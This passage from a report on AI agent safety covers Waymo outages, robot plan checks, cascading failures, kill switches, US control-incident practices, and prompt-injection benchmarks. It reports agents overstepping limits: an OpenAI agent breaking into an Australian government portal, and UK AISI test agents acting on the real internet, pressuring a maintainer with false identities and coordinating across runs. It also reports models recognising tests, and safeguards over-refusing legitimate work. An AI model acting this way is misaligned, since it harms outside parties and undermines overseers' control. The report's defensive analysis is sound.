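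Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human involvement would make them safer. He blames regulators for requiring the connection. CBS reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection, so it is unclear how much the network contributed.

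The 7,000 crossings give Riggs's argument some support, but Waymo hasn't published how often an assistant told a car not to go. If the answer was almost always "go", the requests added very little safety. If one answer in 500 prevented a crash, dropping the requests would be a mistake on an ordinary day but might still be right in a blackout, when each delay can hold up an ambulance. The blackout marker is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the requests for isolated faults.

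Waiting won't help in emergencies that nobody has prepared for. Koopman argued in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Waiting can also create a new problem. Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery during the gridlock of the July 2026 holiday and blocked traffic for hours.

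Autonomous cars can also keep driving when they should stop. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections for similar incidents in May.

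The ban works like least privilege for a car. The state can't repair the software, but it can keep the cars off the roads where a mistake would happen at high speed near construction workers. It could impose the ban because the April rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size and speed, where it drives and in what weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Before those rules, the department's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the whole permit.

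### Robots that follow a language model's plan

A barrier function can keep a robot's arm from hitting someone, but it can't detect the danger of placing a box in front of a fire exit, because the box moves slowly, touches nobody and stops where planned. This limitation matters when a language model turns a request such as "tidy the corridor" into steps for a robot's motors, since a mistaken or malicious plan can consist entirely of gentle movements.

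RoboGuard, a check that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), examines the plan before the robot moves. Suppose one of its general rules is never to block an emergency exit, and someone tricks the robot's planning model into leaving a box there:

1. A second language model reads the general rules and a map of the robot's surroundings, with labels for rooms and objects. It never sees the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence it.
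2. It turns each general rule into specific ones for this building, such as "never put anything down at door 3", and expresses them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen.
3. An ordinary program compares the plan with these formulas. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that obeys the formulas and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original.

In simulations and tests on a real robot, attackers tricked the planning model into producing unsafe plans. The robots carried out these plans about 92 per cent of the time without RoboGuard and under 3 per cent of the time with it. They did about as well on harmless tasks with or without RoboGuard.

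The first step works like CaMeL, and the third is exact, so persuasion cannot create an exception. The second step is much weaker. If the map doesn't show that door 3 is an emergency exit, or the second model misses it, the program will enforce an incomplete set of rules. The researchers also chose the places and rules used in the tests.

Household robots can also cause harm without an attacker, for example by leaving the gas on after making soup. *IS-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated household tasks, checks whether the model controlling the robot takes each precaution at the right moment. Telling models to reason about safety first improved their precautions, but they often finished fewer tasks. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, newer models still finished at most a third of their chores safely. Those chores were probably harder than the ones a company would sell a robot to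 do, but they include the sort of work people would want a robot for.

### Safety standards for robots

Safety standards for robots mostly predate language models. ISO, the international standards body, published its standard for personal care robots, including mobile servants, in 2014 (ISO 13482). By 2025, a revision for service robots more generally was in draft. The current edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025, but it concerns machines in workplaces, where an employer can put up a fence and train the staff.

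Humanoid robots don't fit these standards well, because many of them have to keep their balance. An emergency stop usually cuts power to a factory arm's motors and the arm stays in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. It was still at an early stage in 2025, and ISO standards typically take about three years to develop. It will apply only to industrial settings, so humanoids in homes will need other rules for how to stop safely near a toddler or on the stairs.

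## How can one failure be kept from spreading?

A humanoid robot that falls over can injure one person, but a faulty update that makes every robot of that model fall over on the same morning could injure thousands before anyone finds the cause.

### Why copies and connections make failures larger

Every copy of a language model has the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. Copies that get similar inputs therefore tend to make similar mistakes, and a prompt injection that works on one will probably work on most of the others. They usually also share the provider's instructions, a runtime check and the companies that keep the service online. OpenAI (2025) reports that several of its websites failed for about three hours on 18 November 2025 because an outside networking company released a faulty configuration. Programs that connected directly to OpenAI's models kept working, so this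 fault probably stopped few agents, but a fault at a different supplier could stop nearly all of them.

Agents can also pass errors to each other. One agent might invent a supplier's account number, a second might pay into that account, and a third might record the payment as verified. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that failures can cascade this way through services that trust one another.

Suppose each agent sends its results to ten others, and each recipient has a 15 per cent chance of accepting a wrong result and passing it on. One error then leads to 1.5 new errors on average, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth round brings about 58. If better checking reduces the chance to 5 per cent, each error leads to only half an error on average, and the whole chain affects about two agents, including the first. So a moderate improvement in checking can make the difference between an error that dies out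 and one that keeps growing. (This assumes that the recipients judge separately. If they are all copies of one model, they may all accept the same wrong result.)

### Two precedents

Nobody has yet seen a million AI agents fail together, but ordinary software has already caused failures of both kinds.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 came from the interaction of automated trading programs. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment company started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. They soon began reselling the contracts to each other. In one 14-second period they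 traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

The contracts lost more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically, leaving few buyers, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent away from the shares' values moments earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

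People still dispute how much the one large sale mattered. The exchange's operator rejected the regulators' emphasis on it, and a British trader who had been placing fake orders that day pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. But the crash could happen without a broken program, because the damage came from the combined effect of many programs, most of which did what their designers intended.

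A failure spread around the world on 19 July 2024 because CrowdStrike, a security company, sent the same new configuration file to millions of Windows computers. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st value where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. If that is roughly right, one faulty file caused a catastrophic outcome without an attacker or an AI agent.

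### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, a provider sends a change to a small share of its users, watches for trouble, and widens the release only if none appears. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its software, but it sent configuration files to everybody at once, including customers who had chosen to delay. If the company had first sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged release for these files.

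The wait delays protection against new attacks, because CrowdStrike's software uses these files to recognise them. An agent provider would face the same problem with a fix for a prompt injection that criminals are already using. The provider could release urgent fixes over a few hours and new features over several weeks.

Staging works well for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which appeared immediately on every machine, but it is much worse at finding rare faults. Suppose an update makes a payment assistant send money to the wrong account once in 100,000 tasks. A first stage of 1,000 assistants doing 20 tasks each has only an 18 per cent chance of producing even one case. Staging also can't help with a malicious web page that a million agents read on the same day, because the provider doesn't control when the page appears.

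### Rate limits and automatic halts

A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much money, can go through in a given time. The only limit on the 2010 selling program rose with trading volume, so it allowed faster selling as trading surged. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand. On 6 May, the program sold that many in about 20 minutes. A fixed limit at the slower pace, about 250 contracts a minute instead of 3,750, would have left much more time for buyers to come forward, but the seller would have been exposed to a fall in the price for five hours.

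A limit on agents has to cover all the copies together as well as each one, as Mohammadi found in his simulation of purchasing agents.

An automatic halt stops all activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, as the five-second pause did. Individual shares had no such pause in 2010. The halt for the whole stock market required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, so it did not trigger. Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any major share whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. This pause would have prevented many of the trades at absurd prices. Regulators later replaced it with price bands and lowered the threshold for the whole market to a 7 per cent fall.

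Halts can also cause damage. On the turbulent morning of 24 August 2015, the new rules stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to work out what some of the funds were worth. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. Stopping can also be unsafe, as it was when Waymo cars stood at intersections during San Francisco's power cut.

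Choosing what to measure is harder for agents than for shares, which have a public price. The company behind a million bill-paying assistants could count payments to accounts that hardly any assistant had paid before, and hold those payments if the number jumped. An operator without such figures may not know which agents are affected and may have to stop them all. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns that poor information about an incident can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension".

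### Using different models

The CrowdStrike file crashed only Windows computers that ran the company's software. A hospital with a different security product on half its computers could have kept part of its work going.

Suppose a million households use the same model, and a fault in it would cost them $2 billion in a day. If the households were spread evenly over four models, a fault in one would cost $500 million. But if each model is as likely to fail as the original, faults would occur about four times as often, and the average loss over time would stay the same. Using several models is still worthwhile because four losses of $500 million, years apart, are easier to survive than one of $2 billion.

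Using several different models also slows changes down, because a company has to test each change on all of them. Diversity provides less protection if the models share a supplier or learned the same mistake from similar training data. It also does little to prevent failures that arise when systems react to each other. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash came from many different firms, but they were all reacting to the same prices.

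### Identifying agents and switching them off

To stop one agent among thousands, an operator needs to know which actions are that agent's. Several companies and groups, including the login company Okta and the OpenID Foundation, have told the US standards agency NIST that each agent should have its own identity, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). They said each identity should carry narrow permissions that the operator can cancel at machine speed. If the identity also records the model version, a provider can cancel access for every agent using a faulty version and leave the others running.

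Isolating a computer may not be enough to stop a failure from spreading, because the agent on it may also have access to a mailbox, a cloud account and a payment service. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this problem and wanted more attention to credential revocation.

After the flash crash, regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account, partly because no single record showed who had traded what across all the markets. The SEC later gave large traders identification numbers and ordered the exchanges to build such a record. If both had existed on 6 May, investigators could have found the main sellers much sooner, though probably not within the few minutes that mattered.

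Revocation works fastest if every service checks an agent's credential at every request, but this slightly delays each action, and all the agents stop if the checking system fails. If services instead accept a credential for an hour without rechecking it, an agent can keep acting for up to an hour after the operator cancels the credential. Serious damage can happen much faster than that, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

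Switching off a faulty system doesn't necessarily repair the damage it caused. CrowdStrike withdrew its file quickly, but a computer that crashes while starting up can't download a correction. Technicians often had to delete the file by hand on each machine, and it took ten days to get about 99 per cent of the affected software running again. If CrowdStrike had built and tested a way for computers to return to the previous file after repeated crashes, many could have recovered by themselves.

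A shutdown has to work without the agent's cooperation. It also has to stop any other agents the agent has started and any scripts it has left behind, and somebody has to deal with half-finished jobs, such as a payment that went out before the agent recorded it. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, recommends working out beforehand what responders can isolate without breaking live systems, and what would happen if they did nothing. Only a drill can show whether the plan works, and drills interrupt ordinary work. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop also expected some agent failures to move faster than people can respond, so the first stop probably has to be automatic, with people deciding when to restart.

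### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that go beyond their limits during training and testing.

The document uses the term "super intelligence" because the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applies the new term to the same systems that US law already calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

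According to the National Law Review (2026), a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures for limiting the task or keeping people in charge. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

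| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. technical controls; 2. trained staff and plans | least privilege, network allowlists, drills, a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. monitoring; 4. testing and protecting the monitors | decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary; logs that agents can't touch |
| Respond | 5. preserving evidence; 6. shutting down unwanted activity | saving the model's weights and its rejected actions; pausing similar agents; revoking credentials |
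| Recover | 7. checking containment before a restart | replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. working with affected parties; 9. telling the government; 10. telling the public | sharing timelines and transcripts with the organisations whose systems the agent entered |

Practices 5 and 6 do the most to keep a failure from spreading. When one agent misbehaves, the operator investigates similar agents for the same failure and pauses them, because every copy may have the same fault. The agencies also recommend cross-checking important facts with a model from a different family. After an incident in training, the operator should avoid a fix that teaches the model to hide the behaviour.

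"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent deletes a database because of a prompt injection, the agencies count the deletion as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. This distinction makes sense for an investigator, because an agent that followed a hidden message needs a different fix from one that broke into a system on its own initiative. But nobody may know in the first hour which happened, and the deletion is equally harmful either way. An operator would do best to stop the agent first and classify the incident later.

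In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the NIST document for leaving out the organisations that agents break into. He counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the program around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on somebody else's system.

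The complaint is partly unfair, since practice 8 calls for AI companies to notify outside parties, even those that weren't the agent's final target. But it doesn't explain how a hospital or a government office can notice an intruding agent or whom to contact about it. The practices also depend on the AI company noticing the incident and choosing to report it. They are voluntary, though the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care.

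### Twelve weeks before anyone told Australia

An incident at Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, shows how slowly notice of a breach can arrive. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health institute, it broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

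| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
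| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The harm was small because the agent apparently reached no patient records, only material such as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But for almost three months, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

Late notice can also mean that evidence is lost, because organisations delete old logs. TechRadar describes 90 days as a typical time for keeping them. An organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had a week left to save the relevant ones when OpenAI's email arrived, and two days by the time its staff had confirmed the problem.

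OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and it then waited another four weeks before reporting it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explains in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He told the inquiry that sending partial information sooner would have been better, and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

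OpenAI missed the stage when an immediate notice would have been most useful. If monitoring had caught the agent the same day, the company could have paused other agents running the same model before they tried the same thing elsewhere. Instead, by October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

### Reporting near misses and preparing for emergencies

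Most existing reporting duties are triggered by harm or a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that an incident in which agents filled a German wiki fits neither category well.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, argues for reporting near misses too. Its main example is a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm. A rule that covered only harm would have kept this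 out of the record, although other testers could learn as much from it as from a successful attack. (The institute had switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 isn't a rate for ordinary products.)

The article proposes a short standard record of each incident that would state what task and tools the agent had, what it did beyond the task, how someone detected and stopped it, whom it affected, and the conditions for resuming work. The evidence should come from logs the agent can't alter, not from its own explanation. A common format would let an investigator see that three companies had the same fault, which is hard when one calls it a safety anomaly and another a research artefact.

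Small developers can't afford protected logs and outside investigators as easily as OpenAI can, so the article suggests shared testing facilities and narrow reporting rules. Companies may also keep quiet for legal reasons. The National Law Review expects lawyers to use the new definitions in lawsuits, so a company that reports a near miss might be supplying evidence against itself. Confidential reports to a government body, with a shorter public summary, would reduce that fear but not remove it.

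Australia may make it compulsory to report cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. In the United States, a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. With the same 72-hour limit, OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have been due by 15 August, counting from when its security team recorded the breach.

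Reports help little in an emergency unless people have already decided how to act on them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs. Developers should write down who escalates an incident and when, practise this regularly, and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. Governments should consider compulsory reporting, protect employees who raise concerns, and coordinate with other countries.

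These are sensible preparations for an incident like CrowdStrike's, where people could still withdraw the file. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the first case, responders can still try to contain and neutralise the system. For the second, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that there is less for such a system to attack.

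## How are safeguards tested, and what do the tests miss?

An operator needs evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The usual test is to give an agent the same tasks with the safeguard on and with it off, then compare the results.

### What a test has to measure

A test should measure how much harm the safeguard prevents, how much harmless work it blocks, and how many tasks the agent still completes safely. If a test measured only the harm prevented, a safeguard that blocks everything could look perfect.

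The comparison with the unguarded agent matters because the safeguard may not be the cause of a good result. When Anthropic had auto mode tested against prompt injections, no attack succeeded, but hardly any succeeded with auto mode off either.

Some studies report a check's accuracy, the share of all actions it judges correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure when dangerous actions are rare. This table uses invented numbers for 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous.

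| Invented check | Dangerous actions blocked (of 100) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never blocks anything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Lenient | 20 | 50 | 98.7% |
| Strict | 90 | 300 | 96.9% |

The lenient check is right 98.7 per cent of the time but misses four in five dangerous actions. If a missed dangerous action costs $1,000 and a false block costs $1, the three checks result in losses of $100,000, $80,050 and $10,300. The least accurate check has by far the smallest loss.

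Better resistance to attack often comes with more refusals of legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests agents on requests that might come from a fraudster. GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks best of all the base models in the main evaluation, but it refused 45.0 per cent of legitimate requests in Chinese and completed only 27.5 per cent. The rate of unnecessary refusals also depends on the safeguard. *SafeHarbor* (2026) reports that, with one small model, its check led to refusals of 9.1 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 22.7 per cent for an older check called LlamaGuard.

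An agent can complete a task without doing so safely. The fraud tests counted a completed request as safe only if the agent had first confirmed it through an independent channel. META-SEA, an agent set-up, completed 90.0 per cent of the legitimate English requests, but only 65.0 per cent after confirming them. It completed the other 25 per cent without checking. Those requests were legitimate, but it might have done the same for a fraudster. The gap was much wider in the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, where GPT-5.6-Terra, working without predictions, completed 97.5 per cent of its chores but only 27.5 per cent with confirmed safety.

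*SafeHarness* (2026) therefore counts the attacked tasks that an agent completes safely, so an agent that never responds scores zero. This is a good measure, but it can't replace a count of the harm. Suppose an unguarded agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks, 50 of them harmfully, and with a safeguard it completes 800, 10 of them harmfully. The safeguard prevents four-fifths of the harm, yet the agent scores worse with it because safe completions fall from 850 to 790. That tradeoff is well worth making if the harm is a deleted customer database, but probably not if it is a wrongly archived email.

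### How benchmarks for agents work

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases with a standard way of scoring them. AgentDojo, published in 2024, set the pattern for prompt injection benchmarks. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email or making bank payments. Testers create an attack by combining one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money somewhere else. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. *Sapien* (2026) pairs every task with every attacker's goal from the same group, which produces 949 attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a runtime check by inserting it just before the agent uses a tool, then measures how many attacks succeed and how many tasks get done.

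AgentDojo's tasks now seem too easy to test safeguards well. *AgentDyn* (2026) has tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it works and can't ignore all third-party instructions, because some are helpful. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed about 80 per cent of tasks under attack on AgentDojo and 53.4 per cent on AgentDyn. The safeguards built around another model, GPT-4o, mostly stopped the attacks on AgentDyn, but they blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed far fewer tasks than without them.

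AgentHarm tests how agents respond to misuse. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and uses its 176 harmful requests, which span 11 categories of harm, alongside 176 harmless requests that involve similar tasks and tools. An agent that refuses any request mentioning a password will do well on the harmful requests but badly on the harmless ones.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of prompt injection, a competition in which the security company Gray Swan had 464 people attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes the text of one marketing email. The attack succeeds only if the assistant marks a message about an important deadline as read and leaves the user with no sign that anything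 went wrong. A program checks the action, and a language model judges whether the final reply conceals the attack. Thirty-two of the 41 scenarios used both checks.

Requiring concealment is an improvement, because a user who sees that the agent has obeyed a stranger can at least react. None of the eight earlier benchmarks in the researchers' comparison required it.

The developers' own tests give more recent results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's.

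| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 (best of 13) | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gray Swan competition, per attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro (worst of 13) | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
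| 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | The Decoder |
| OpenAI's attacks typed into the chat | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| OpenAI's attacks hidden in emails, web pages and files | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Ranking the models by this table would be a mistake, because it mixes success rates per attempt with success rates after repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, which is worse than a rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. The competition's rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts, asked for a verdict on 67,634 of them and succeeded in 8,648, which is 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of those submitted for a verdict.

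Developers don't all test the same things. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares what four of them had published on prompt injection by about mid-2026. Anthropic covered tools, coding, computer use and browsing, and for some tests showed how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, for agents connected to other services. Google had published no injection test for Gemini, and Meta relied on the AgentDojo benchmark.

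### Why a good score may not last

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which new attacks got past defences that had reportedly stopped every attack in earlier tests. Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition every quarter with new scenarios. This keeps the test current, but models' scores from different quarters aren't directly comparable.

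The competition also gave attackers information that a criminal would normally have to find out or guess. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each attack had to work in a single turn, while a criminal can follow up with another email. The researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, but that seems too strong, since volunteers may not have found the best attacks in three weeks.

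Many tests use simulated tools. In some of Gray Swan's scenarios, a language model made up what the tools returned, and in others the tools gave prepared answers. These tests can show whether an agent will try to do something harmful, but they reveal much less about safeguards outside the model, because a simulated mail server doesn't refuse a deletion and a simulated bank has no spending limit. A company that uses narrow credentials and a good sandbox may therefore be better protected than its model's score suggests, or worse protected if the real sandbox has a hole that the simulation left out.

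Test results also depend on how the agent's responses are scored. Gray Swan's model judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10 and passed those above 7, a threshold the researchers based on earlier competitions and didn't tune on this one. Even a simple rule can be debatable. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful once the agent uses the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found a refusal in 5 to 28 per cent of the successes scored this way. If the tool sends money, the rule is right, because the money is sent despite the refusal. But the rule is misleading for judging whether the agent went along with the attacker.

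Sometimes the checks that grade a run give no definite answer. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen without predictions finished safely in 23.0 per cent of all runs, but in 31.4 per cent of the runs with a definite answer. About 27 per cent of the runs therefore had no definite answer, which a reader couldn't work out from either percentage alone.

The most worrying problem is that a model may recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported "some concerning hints" of it in Opus 4.8, and its later system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as significant in Mythos 5 too. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

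An agent that behaves better when it detects a test makes the system look safe even without the safeguard, and gives the safeguard few dangerous actions to catch. An agent might also mistake a real computer for part of a test and do things to it that it wouldn't otherwise do. More realistic tests should help with the first problem but may make the second worse, because the more closely a test resembles the real world, the easier it is to mistake the real world for a test.

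### The UK institute's runs of July 2026

Something like the second error may have happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs, the worst of which was the failed attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

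AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents didn't break out of their sandbox. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to infer that it had to exceed its limits to solve the challenge. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents did the same in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

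It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026).

The average of 8 per cent isn't a failure rate for products, because customers can't buy these models in this configuration and few of them ask an agent to break into a network. It also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
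|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. If the institute repeated the exercise with the same models, it might find 2 such runs or 30.

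The result still matters, because a single case is enough to prove that something can happen. It also revealed that nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped everything within about an hour of the alert.

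### Principles for testers

AISI concluded that it and other evaluators should justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, watch evaluations live with the means to block an action, and assume that a capable agent may go beyond its task. They should also check that the task can be solved by the intended route. The first three measures mainly keep the test from hurting anyone. The last makes the result easier to interpret, because an agent may behave very differently on an impossible task than on a hard one.

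Testing an agent without internet access is safer, but agents in ordinary use often have that access, so such a test may miss what AISI found. The institute hopes finer network controls will preserve most of the realism.

It also makes sense to test a safeguard against an opponent who knows how it works. *Sapien* does this for rules about which actions an agent may take. It gives the rules to a second agent, which looks for a permitted way to reach the attacker's goal, and counts the attack as successful if the agent finds one. This is a harsher test than replaying old attacks, but it misses any attack the second agent isn't capable of finding.

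Testers outside the company have less reason to choose tests that make the safeguards look good, but they need access. AISI could switch off the filters only because the developers trust it with that access. AISI plans to have METR independently review the July incident. A cheaper way to bring in outsiders is a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. Anthropic ran a week-long bounty for prompt injection on a live system, then published the results with Opus 4.8.

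### How much developers disclose

Most people who use an agent can't test it and have to rely on what its developer publishes. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concern safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries (56 per cent) are empty. The share of empty safety entries is highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66 per cent, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44 per cent.

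The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They could document outside testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Scores for what the agents can do were easier to find, though only nine agents had them. HubSpot, which sells business software, said that an outside firm had tried to break into its agents, but gave neither the method nor the results.

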